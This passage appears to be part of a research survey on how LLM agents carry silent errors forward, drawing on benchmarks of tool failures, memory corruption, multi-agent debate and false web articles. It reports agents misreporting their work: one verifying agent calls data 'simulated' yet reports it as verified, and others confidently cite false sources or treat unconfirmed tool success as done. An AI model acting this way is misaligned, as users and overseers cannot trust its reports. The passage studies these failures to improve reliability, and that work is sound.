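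The environment records which values came from unreliable tools and rejects any call that uses one as an argument. It rejected 11.99% of all calls under silent failures, 9.67% under explicit failures and 9.89% when the replacement did a different job. The agents never passed an error message on to another tool, so most of the rejected calls under explicit failures probably used values from the decoys, which are present in every version. Agents may turn to decoys more often when the proper tools are missing. Because the rejection rate covers both decoys and replacements, it is a poor measure of how often agents reuse a value from a silently failing replacement.

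The error analysis in *PlanBench-XL* separates the three kinds of replacement tool by tracking only those tools, in runs that contained all three kinds. After a silent failure, agents passed the returned value to a later tool in 42.2% of cases. The share was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Replacements that did a different job caused little trouble, since they made up at most 3% of the replacement tools that any model called. Agents could evidently tell from the name and description that such a tool did something else, but a silently failing tool's description matches what they need.

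Sometimes an agent only searched for tools that would use the failed tool's expected output. It did not pass the false value as an argument, but it still planned as if the failed step had succeeded.

This may be why a silent failure is so harmful even though the environment blocks the false value at the next call. In failed runs with replaced tools, agents had already found at least one useful tool before 71.1% of their unproductive calls but called something else. When the experimenters told agents that were about to stop with a wrong answer to keep exploring, up to five times per task, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points for most models.

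The reuse figures in *PlanBench-XL* are a limited guide to real systems because the experiment rejects any call that contains the false value. An ordinary database would accept a false order number and return somebody else's order. The experiment therefore measures only whether the agent copies the false value into the next call, not the damage that the second tool's result could do. The rejection may also alert the agent that something is wrong.

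The other difficulty is that some of the planted values are absurd. One silently failing tool returns "tuna" as a refund status, which is too implausible to count as a silent error in the sense used here. Its reuse shows how little some agents check what they pass on, but they could well have passed on a believable status such as "refunded" more often. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a design that can measure this difference. For each of 418 factual questions, it prepares three false search results: one that was once true or is easy to confuse with the truth, one that is the right answer to some other question, and one that is invented or extreme, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

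In *PlanBench-XL*, whether a failed run gave the user a wrong value depended largely on the model. When runs with replaced tools failed, GPT-5.4 usually said that it could not determine the answer (80.6% of failures), and Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching until the run ended (85.1%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B usually gave a wrong value (65.9% and 71.7%). The models made up some of these values or took them from unrelated tools, so the replaced tools did not cause all of them.

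### Database changes and memory

A false value written to a database outlasts the run, unlike a false argument in a lookup. When the agent in the lamp example records the exchange, the brass lamp becomes part of the order, and the next agent to open that order will read it as an established fact. The dependency graph then extends across runs that share no history. RITE cannot measure this because Zhang and colleagues disabled every step that would have written to the company's systems.

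Agents also write to their own memory, the notes that a program saves and puts into later prompts. *StateWise* (2026) tested 150 cases in which one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing, while the other records, the task and the initial files stayed the same. The corrupted record led to more failed tasks and more unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed, as happened after RITE's open failures.

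A wrong claim in a conversation can survive because the program stores it, or because the user believes it and asks questions based on it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct or a wrong version. The two versions differed in one claim, for instance about a person's preferences or plans. They could then give one version to the program that updates the memory and the other to a language model that played the user and wrote the next question.

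This makes four versions of each conversation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the error is present at a given later turn and 0 if it isn't. Its first subscript states whether the memory received the correct ($c$) or the erroneous ($e$) reply, and its second states which of them the simulated user received. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all conversations, the effects of the memory route and the question route are

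$$\text{PE}_M = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ec}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}], \qquad \text{PE}_Q = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ce}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}].$$

The total effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y_{ee}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}]$, compares the conversations in which both received the error with those in which neither did.

In ordinary replies the error faded quickly. The total effect fell from 58 percentage points after one turn to 4 after twelve turns for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 64 to 7 for OLMo3-7B. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to a direct test question about the false claim. An error can therefore seem gone because the conversation has moved on, and come back when somebody asks about the subject again.

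The memory route had the stronger effect on both of these longer-lasting measures. Together, the two routes usually had no more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and often had less, presumably because one route is enough to produce the error. The effects also varied by type of claim, as false preferences mostly survived in memory, while false plans did more to change what the simulated user asked next.

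To check this result, Xiao and colleagues restored the correct dialogue, the correct memory, or both shortly before the third turn after the error. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B the direct question over the following turns. Restoring only the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, so correcting the conversation alone would have left most of it in place. Restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%.

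How long a false claim lasts also depends on how the program organises its memory. In the main experiment, the model rewrote a summary after every turn, and the false claim gradually dropped out. A second version stored each turn as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. The false entry stayed in storage for the rest of the conversation because nothing overwrote it.

These results come from two small models, and the error was in the assistant's own reply rather than in a tool result. Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the false claim entered the memory after the wrong reply but not after the correct one, which left 125 for one model and 120 for the other. The study therefore measures how long a stored error lasts, but not how often a wrong claim gets stored.

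*MemDoctor* found that 80% of its distorted records were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. Across all cases, with and without other supporting evidence, these records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over the control runs. The agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of the resulting wrong answers, so a reader would have seen a source for the false statement.

The agent can also create new copies of an error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a stored error affecting later behaviour and the error being reproduced, which happens when the agent draws a new lesson from that behaviour and stores it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this loop in a driving agent that saves its past routes as examples. The agent retrieves a flawed route, uses it to plan another flawed route and saves the result. Deleting the original record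 would then leave the error in the new one.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share a task, one of them may read a false tool result and report only its conclusion, so the others cannot inspect the result itself. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three agents answering questions about facts, common sense and morals. One agent had read a false passage supporting a wrong answer. It didn't know the passage was false, and no agent had instructions to deceive.

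The misinformed agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first message in 30 to 64% of the debates, depending on the model and the type of question. Agents that disagreed with it switched to its answer no more often than they switched to the answer of any other dissenting colleague, but it dissented far more often, which gave its colleagues more chances to switch. The others adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases if it spoke last in each round, and in at most 17% if it spoke first.

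Exchanging messages could therefore do more harm than good. Becker and colleagues compared the debates with a majority vote among three independent answers, again with one based on the false passage. Debate was never significantly better, and on moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points. In the independent vote, the misinformed agent sends nothing to the other two, so they can outvote it. When two or three agents had read the passage, a vote usually confirmed the error, while debate sometimes corrected it.

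These debates show the effect of especially misleading text, since Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other language models had confirmed as supporting the wrong answer. Errors can decrease in other arrangements. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents revise one another's text in sequence. Over chains of three agents, a score for factual inconsistencies fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models in these chains had made the errors themselves. A revising agent can often use general knowledge to recognise an invented claim, but not to check the colour of a particular customer's lamp.

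### False facts on web pages

A web agent's observations are the pages it visits. Experiments often test whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a page, but changing a fact on the page tests whether the agent believes it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a scenario in which a shop raises the price of an item to 1.2 times the original. The prompt explains how the total should add up and tells the agent to stop if the total is abnormal or inconsistent, a warning that an agent facing a silent error would not normally have.

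Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, gave no such warning. They added one false article to an invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, rather than altering an existing page. Since the people, companies and events in this web do not exist, a model cannot answer from memory. For each of 587 questions, the false article appeared as the first result of the agent's first search. It contained made-up figures, studies or quotations, but no instructions. The agent could search again and read any number of other articles, several of which supported the correct answer.

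| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

With a false article present, GPT-5 kept only 28% of its original success rate, less than any other model in RITE. It made about as many tool calls with the false article (6.61 on average) as without it (6.45), so it evidently did not respond to the conflict by searching more. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool answered 98% of the questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were not too hard to answer from the available articles.

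Shah and Ozgur did not test lower ranks, so the effect may depend heavily on the article's position at the top of the list. Newer models may also do better. The search tool worked correctly and returned a false document, whereas in RITE the tool's own output was wrong. But the agent's situation is much the same in both cases, because it receives a plausible claim with no sign of a fault.

The models usually remained confident in their final answers even when they were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o made six tool calls on a question about standards for edge computing, then cited standards that existed only in the false article. It did not mention that no other source supported them. A user who saw only this answer would have had no reason to suspect the confident statement or its citation.

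## How far the error travels before the failure shows

In the lamp example, the customer might object to the confirmation message, five steps after the wrong finish entered the history, or might not notice until the brass lamp arrives, after the run has ended. Until then, every further call, sum or message can build on the wrong value.

### Steps and shares of a run

Suppose that the agent's state first deviates from the correct one at step $o$ (the origin) and that a symptom becomes visible at step $s$. In a run of $T$ steps, the distance is

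$$d = s - o \ \text{ steps, or } \ \frac{s - o}{T} \ \text{ of the run.}$$

The number of steps between the error and the visible failure roughly measures how much work the agent does based on the wrong result. Expressing that number as a share of the run's total steps makes short and long runs comparable, since five steps are more than half of a nine-step run but only about 3% of a 150-step run.

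Some researchers define a symptom as the first observation that reveals a problem, such as an error message, while others define it as the wrong final answer. In many runs, no observation reveals the problem, so the wrong final answer is the only symptom.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an error went unnoticed for 21 steps. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, its command to enter that folder failed without printing anything. A successful command would also have printed nothing, so the agent assumed it was in the right place and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. When it tried to save its work at step 23, Git reported an error because the folder was not a repository.

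### A simple survival model

A small model, meant only as an illustration, helps to show what the distance depends on. Suppose that each later step exposes the error with probability $p$, that the agent acts on the exposure with probability $q$, and that acting always removes the error. The probability that the error survives $n$ steps is then

$$S(n) = (1 - pq)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the agent has a 0.06 probability of removing the error at any given step. The error lasts about 17 steps on average, and its probability of surviving ten steps is $0.94^{10}$, or about 0.54. Doubling either $p$ or $q$ lowers that probability to 0.28. Because only the product of the two matters, plentiful evidence helps little if the agent ignores it.

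The model assumes that every step is equally likely to expose the error. In the lamp example, an agent could notice that "brass" is wrong when it reads the product record, but not when it makes the payment. These differences matter a lot in long runs. Suppose that half of all errors can never be detected, while agents remove the other half at a rate of 12% per step. The average rate at the start is still 6%, but after 50 steps about 50% of the errors survive, compared with 5% in the simple model.

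The steps also have to be independent, but in real runs they are not. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, every step was labeled as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

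Hard tasks may explain part of this jump, since they produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes the next. Wang and colleagues point to better evidence from an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues put wrong outputs into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell.

Rahman and colleagues judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, and they did not judge observations. By this standard, trusting a plausible wrong tool result is not a mistake, and neither are the sensible steps that follow from it. A silent error could therefore run through a whole task without adding a wrong step to their statistics. Even among the failures they recorded in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct in 84.1% of cases.

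How often an error is discovered depends heavily on the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error reports exposed what the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. A single value of $p$ or $q$ for all agents would hide this difference.

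Finally, the simple model has no deadline, so given enough steps the agent is certain to remove the error, even if it has already sent the wrong lamp. Wang and colleagues describe a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of a new error at each step and $b$ is 0.05. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 increases the probability that a run completes 100 steps without failing for good from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

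For one wrong value that is already in the history, the probability that the agent corrects it before the run fails for good is

$$\frac{r}{r + b},$$

if the run is long enough. With $r = 0.06$, as in the simple model, and $b = 0.05$, this is 0.55, so 45% of such errors end in failure however long the agent continues. A longer run increases both outcomes. After five steps, the agent has corrected 24% of the errors and 20% have become irreversible. After 20 steps, the figures are 49% and 41%.

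### Early and late errors in RITE

RITE plants wrong values at different points in a workflow and lets the agent continue from there, which allows a rough test of the simple model. Under that model, early errors should do less harm because they leave more steps in which to discover and correct them.

Agents noticed 26.4% of early errors, 17.5% of those in the middle, and an even smaller share of late ones. An agent counted as noticing an error only if it named an anomaly and then acted on it. Yet early errors led to the lowest success rate, 0.309, compared with 0.384 for errors in the middle and 0.395 for late ones.

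Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early error is easier to notice because the agent carries fewer other observations from previous steps, but that more steps remain for the wrong value, or an incomplete correction, to affect. This resembles the model with irreversible failure, in which extra steps give the agent more chances both to correct the error and to fail irreversibly.

There is another explanation for the lower success rate. Dividing each success rate by the corresponding Retention gives the approximate rate with the correct value, and this was also lower for the early cases:

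| Position | Planted values | Success with correct value (approximate) | Success with wrong value | Loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 128 | 0.774 | 0.309 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Middle | 26 | 0.850 | 0.384 | 0.466 | 0.452 |
| Late | 13 | 0.840 | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.470 |

The wrong value lowered the success rate by almost exactly the same number of percentage points in the early and middle positions. Because the early tasks were harder, the same drop left a smaller share of their original success rate. Early errors therefore appear more harmful than middle ones when measured by Retention, but not when measured by the risk difference.

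The middle and late groups are also very small, with 26 and 13 values. The middle group's advantage in success would have disappeared if all ten models had failed on two more of its values, and the late group's if they had failed on little more than one. Zhang and colleagues did not match the positions for workflow or type of error, either of which could produce a difference of this size.

The type of error mattered much more than its position. The two kinds of category error, which had the lowest Retention, were also noticed least often, at 9.9% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a wrong number or identifier against the reply from the tool that produced it, but that a wrong category, such as "blockchain" for the football viewer, looks odd only in context.

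Noticing errors does not explain the whole pattern, though. Agents noticed 34.2% of the shifted numbers, the highest rate for any type, but Retention for these was only 0.297. They noticed similar but wrong people and items less often, in 25.8% of cases, yet Retention was twice as high. An agent may doubt a number and still fail to find the right one, or find it and then use it poorly. The simple model leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that acting on a noticed error removes it.

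### When coding-agent errors begin and become visible

To find out when errors start without being planted, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The runs came from seven models, each used in three agent programs. Of the runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

In each failed run, annotators marked the error that led to the failure (the decisive error) and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. They also marked the point after which the agent never got back on course (lock-in).

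| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign, if any | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

A typical run was therefore locked into failure before anything visibly went wrong. In the website example, lock-in came at step 6, when the agent settled on the wrong folder, 17 steps before Git reported an error. Lock-in is judged in hindsight, however. Zhao and colleagues observed no recovery after this point, but they did not test whether a better agent, or the same agent on another attempt, could have recovered.

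The median interval between the error and lock-in within a single run was one step. The medians in the table are about five steps apart, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median interval. In 39% of the failed runs there was no interval, while in 239 runs the error remained correctable for more than ten steps. At the illustrative removal rate of 6% per step, an agent with only one step would seldom correct the error in time.

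Signs of trouble were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In terms of the simple model, $p$ was similar in the two groups but $q$ differed. This comparison probably makes the failing agents look worse at responding than they were, because in many failed runs the first sign appeared only after lock-in, when a response could no longer count.

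Whether an observer can see the failure also depends on what they know about the task. Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the beginning of a run and judge whether it had already passed lock-in. It recognised 18.2% of the runs that had when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before lock-in. An agent can do competent work that doesn't meet the task's requirements, and an observer who doesn't know those requirements may not notice the error.

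Only 18% of agents stopped soon after lock-in. Another 24% realised something was wrong but tried to repair the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps. How long a run continues therefore depends partly on how persistent the agent is, and it can continue for many steps even if the original error affects nothing new.

These timings describe ordinary agent mistakes much more than wrong tool results. Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of the decisive errors to agents that ignored, forgot or misread information they already had, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability. The remaining 9.4% fell into the environment category, which consists mainly of outside obstacles. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind current ones. No combination of model and agent program solved more than 45% of the tasks. The analysis also left out runs that timed out or broke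 off, which may have removed some of the longest failures.

### How reliably people can locate the origin

Measuring how far an error travels accurately depends on correctly identifying where it started. Zhao and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators on the timing of events, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1). But Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations before people checked and finalised them, and two people who correct the same draft will tend to agree more than two who start from nothing.

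People who worked without such a draft agreed far less. In *LongRCA Bench*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind RITE), 22 graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. A language model summarised the events to help them navigate the logs but did not suggest a cause. Two students chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then resolved the disagreements and removed the cases that remained ambiguous.

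In the resulting 1,140 failed runs, a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. The median run lasted 145 steps, so the typical error seems to have entered well after the halfway point. That is much later than in the coding runs, where the median error came at step 7 and the median run lasted 27 steps. The difference may come from the tasks, since 685 of the 1,140 runs involved travel planning, or from how the logs divide work into steps. In one case, five consecutive "steps" were parts of a single output by one agent.

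*LongRCA Bench* warns against reading the 48 steps as propagation. The figure counts everything that happened after the error, including unrelated work. In one travel plan, though, the error did persist. At step 73, an agent began recording nightly accommodation prices as two-night totals. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but left the decisive error in the accommodation total.

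Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs. The failure in these runs built up gradually, so any distance measured from the error to the visible failure would depend on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

### Contradicting evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at what happens between the origin and the failure. They analysed 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions that often require web research, supplied 88 of the runs, and a second collection supplied the other seven.

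Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each complete log and filling in a 38-field record according to a written protocol of about four pages. The instance had to identify the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then list the points at which agents reused the false belief or other incorrect state. It also recorded any evidence against the error, whether an agent noticed a problem, and how the agents responded. It had to cite a place in the log for every step it named so that a reader could check it. A pilot on 20 runs revealed 14 places where the protocol's categories did not fit, and Wang and colleagues revised the categories before continuing.

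The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from error to symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps. Both medians cover only the 88 Who&When runs. The distance in steps varied widely, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126, partly because the two main systems differ in run length. The median was 18 steps for Magentic-One, whose runs are long, and five for CaptainAgent, whose runs usually last about ten steps.

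In this protocol, the symptom is the step that delivers the failing output as final, or the step where the run ends. The 0.67 is therefore not the delay before the first visible sign, which is what the coding study measured. In more than half of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Without the filter, those errors might have travelled further, or an agent might have caught them.

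In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. The other 27 runs had no such evidence. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered, whereas the simple model spreads exposure evenly over the later steps.

Agents acted on contradicting evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. One verifying agent remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Together, the 60 runs in which an agent ignored the evidence or carried on despite it make up 88% of those with contradicting evidence.

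An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the false belief or other deviated state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one, so the same problem came back in another form.

The absence of any complete correction follows largely from the study's design. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each one they recorded a fault whose consequences reached the end. If an agent had fully corrected that fault, the run might have succeeded, or the annotator would have had to record a different fault. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs they studied, usually within about five steps.

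The annotations also haven't been checked directly by humans. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude placed the error's origin within one step of that label in 59% of the 88 runs. It placed the origin earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin doesn't necessarily conflict with the label, because a false assumption can enter the plan before an agent makes the decisive mistake based on it. But these labels can't be used to check Claude's judgment of which evidence contradicted the error, and the 72% and 88% figures depend on that judgment.

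Few of the errors came from tools. Wang and colleagues classified seven of the 95 as faults in the interface to a tool and one as a fault in an external system. The others included 40 wrong decisions by agents with adequate information and 25 invented facts or results. The failure began with a wrong tool result in at most eight runs, or 8%. The classification does not separate silent faults from reported ones.

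In another ten runs, the failure began when an agent misread or dropped a correct observation. As with silent errors, the agent continued with a false belief about what a tool had returned. The symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps later, compared with six for wrong decisions and five for inventions. Wang and colleagues give no separate distance for the eight faults in tools and external systems.

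## Whether later observations contradict the error in time

In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. But a record about the right subject may not refute the wrong value, and a refutation comes too late if the agent has already acted on that value. *SSCBench*, which He and colleagues built on τ-bench's simulated customer service, is designed to establish for each run whether an observation refuted the planted value and whether the agent received it before using that value.

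### What counts as counterevidence

An observation, or several taken together, counts as counterevidence in *SSCBench* only if it meets five conditions:

- Authority: its source is at least as authoritative about the fact as the source of the wrong value. An agent's own earlier statement never qualifies.
- Same entity: it concerns the same lamp or reservation, not a similar one.
- Same scope: it describes the same state or request. A reservation that the agent read before asking for a change cannot show whether the change went through.
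- Independence: it comes from information that the fault has not altered. It can arrive in the same message as the wrong value, provided that this part of the message is intact.
- Sufficiency: it contradicts the wrong value when combined with what the agent can already know about the task and its tools. Facts that only the experimenter can see do not count.

A relevant record refutes the error only when the agent has enough information to contradict it. The lamp's product record is not enough until the agent knows which variant the customer has. If the agent reads that record first and learns the variant later, the counterevidence is complete only at the later step.

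Some apparent contradictions don't count as counterevidence. If the customer paid 60 dollars for the lamp, and the catalogue now lists small black lamps at 60 dollars and small brass ones at 65, the price suggests that the lamp is black. But shops change their prices, so an old order may not match today's catalogue. He and colleagues therefore reject a price mismatch as counterevidence. They also reject naming patterns that an experimenter might spot in the stored data, unless the agent can learn from the task what the pattern means.

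### Before the first use, after it, or never

Three moments determine whether the evidence was in time. The agent receives the wrong value at step $T_F$. The counterevidence is complete at step $T_E$, which is infinite if this never happens during the run. At step $T_S$, the agent first uses the affected fact after receiving the wrong value, by sending a message, calling a tool or handing over work whose content depends on it. Comparing $T_E$ with $T_S$ gives three conditions:

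$$
\text{evidence is}\;
\begin{cases}
\text{early} & \text{if } T_E < T_S,\\
\text{late} & \text{if } T_S < T_E < \infty,\\
\text{absent} & \text{if } T_E = \infty.
\end{cases}
$$

In the lamp example, the agent receives the wrong finish at step 1 and first uses it at step 3. The row for item 4471, which contradicts the finish, arrives at step 2, so the evidence is early. If the agent had searched only for brass variants, the evidence would have been late if it looked up the full record after using the finish, and absent if it never looked up the record.

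An agent can use the fact without adopting the error, for example by telling the customer "the order lists brass, but the product record shows black." Adoption requires at least one step that treats the wrong value, or something derived from it, as true, and the first such step is $T_U$. Repeating a doubtful value only to check it is not adoption. He and colleagues sort the runs by $T_S$ rather than $T_U$ because a run without adoption has no $T_U$, so its evidence could not be called early or late.

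These definitions separate claims that a single adoption rate combines. Adoption alone shows that the error spread. Knowing that counterevidence appeared at some point in the run adds little, because it may have appeared after the damage was done. Only adoption despite early counterevidence shows that the agent relied on a wrong value it could have rejected.

### Four faults in airline and retail tasks

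*SSCBench* plants one of four faults. The details in these examples are invented:

- Wrong return date (airline): a customer who flies out on 20 May and back on 24 May appears to fly back on 18 May. The outbound flight, still correct in the same observation, makes that date impossible.
- Wrong payment category (airline): a gift card appears as a credit card. The payment identifier in the same observation is still that of the gift card, which refutes the category if the agent has learned what the identifier stands for.
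- Swapped option (retail): an order lists a brass lamp instead of a black one. The product record refutes this once the agent can match the item to its variant.
- False success report (airline): the agent asks for a flight change and the tool returns "status: success", but the reservation stays as it was. Reading the reservation again after the request exposes the error.

There are 30 cases of each fault, 120 in total. He and colleagues included a case only if they could record at least one legitimate continuation in which the agent received the counterevidence before it first used the fact. That continuation had to use the agent's normal tools and information available to it. So when a run lacked the evidence, the agent could have obtained it but didn't.

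Five models ran with the same instructions and tools: DeepSeek-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three attempted each case up to three times and the other two once, for a total of 1,191 faulty runs. The main results use only each model's first attempt at each case, which leaves 531 runs in which the agent used the affected fact.

A program labelled the events in each run. To test it, three reviewers independently labelled 120 runs without seeing the program's labels or the model's name, and a fourth settled every disagreement. The program matched the final human labels for adoption in 111 of the 120 runs, and for the timing of the evidence in 66 of the 70 runs where this applied. Given these labelling errors, a difference of a few runs between groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

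### When the evidence arrived

The wrong return date and the wrong payment category came with their own refutation, so the evidence was early in all 299 of these runs. With the swapped option it was early in 40 runs, late in 49 and absent in two. The false success report produced the largest differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Early evidence | Late evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
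| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

GPT-5.6-Luna always checked the reservation before relying on the reported success, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked it. GPT-5.6-Terra usually checked, but only after using the report. Neither price nor size obviously explains the pattern, since DeepSeek-Flash checked far more often than the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

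The timing could also change when the same model repeated the same case. In 11 of the 89 combinations of case and model with usable repetitions, the agent got the evidence early in one run and late or never in another. An experimenter can guarantee that evidence is available, but has to examine each run to see whether the agent obtained it.

### Adoption with and without timely evidence

| Fault | Adopted with early evidence | Adopted with late evidence | Adopted with no evidence |
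|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong return date | 149 of 149 | no such runs | no such runs |
| Wrong payment category | 89 of 150 | no such runs | no such runs |
| Swapped option | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 | no such runs |
| False success report | 17 of 57 | 27 of 27 | 57 of 57 |

In the return-date case, every agent received an itinerary with the return before the departure, and every agent went on to treat the return date as a fact. An agent could notice the error only by comparing two dates in the same reservation, and it had no particular reason to compare them. The outbound flight date also wasn't enough to work out the correct return date, so an agent that noticed the error would have had to ask the customer or look elsewhere.

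For the swapped option, agents adopted the error in 60% of the runs with early evidence and in all but one of the runs with late evidence. These figures leave out ten control cases. Under a stricter rule for admitting cases, agents adopted the error in 6 of 13 runs with early evidence and 16 of 16 with late evidence, so the difference remains but rests on very few runs. The 30 cases also come from only 15 orders, so they are not fully independent.

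Agents adopted the false success report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but in only 17 of those 101 was the evidence against it already in their history. In another 27 they obtained the evidence after first using the report, and in 57 they never obtained it. In these 84 runs the agents had failed to look before using the report, which is a different weakness from looking and drawing the wrong conclusion. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that answer questions from documents, separating those that answer without properly inspecting the evidence from those that read it and still answer wrongly.

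The 100% adoption rate with late or absent evidence is less informative than it looks, because an agent that mentions or relies on a tool-confirmed update without having seen contrary evidence will almost inevitably treat the update as done. In all 101 runs with adoption, the first use of the report was also the first wrong use. Only the 57 runs with early evidence show how agents treat evidence they already have.

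Even when agents checked the reservation early, how often they relied on the false report varied widely by model, with an average of 30%. GPT-5.6-Luna did so in one of 29 such runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra in both of its runs. DeepSeek-Flash must therefore account for 13 or 14 of the 17 cases, depending on the single run by Claude Sonnet 5. That is about half of DeepSeek-Flash's 25 runs with an early check.

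### What changing the set-up shows

All these comparisons between early and late evidence are descriptive, because the agents decided when to look, and an agent that checks a reservation before replying may be more careful in other ways too. He and colleagues therefore ran two paired checks, each comparing the same models on cases with and without a single change.

In one check, run only on the two DeepSeek models, the authoritative source was altered to agree with the wrong value, so nothing contradicted it. Adoption of the swapped option rose from 22 to 25 of 25 pairs, and adoption of the false success report rose from 47 to 56 of 56. The chance of finding a contradiction had therefore reduced adoption by 12 and 16 percentage points. This benefit is modest, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never re-read a reservation in the main experiment, so a correct one could hardly have helped it.

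The other check concerned the false success report and four of the models. He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted the agent to read the reservation again:

| Outcome in 115 pairs | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived before the first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the false report | 76 | 115 |

Without the cue, 18 agents still re-read the reservation, but none did so in time, and all 115 runs ended in adoption. Because the models and cases stayed the same, the change in the interface best explains the increase. It is less certain that the cue worked by getting the evidence to the agent sooner, because it might also have made agents more doubtful of the report in general. He and colleagues do not claim to have separated these effects. The evidence itself was probably part of the explanation, since adoption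 also rose in the altered-source check when re-reading could no longer reveal a contradiction.

If an agent checks results only when something prompts it to, a program can do the checking instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a program that follows each change with a read-only check of whether the intended effect has occurred. The check returns true, false or unknown. It needs the "unknown" option because some databases take a moment to show a change, and a check made too soon would contradict a correct report of success.

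Agents also seem to respond weakly when confirmation is missing. In controlled tests of consequential actions, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may carry on without the decisive support for an action, and that they react more strongly when the person making the request contradicts it. A customer who objects "but my lamp is black" may therefore be more likely to prompt the agent to reconsider than a missing record would.

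### Why evidence in the history may not be enough

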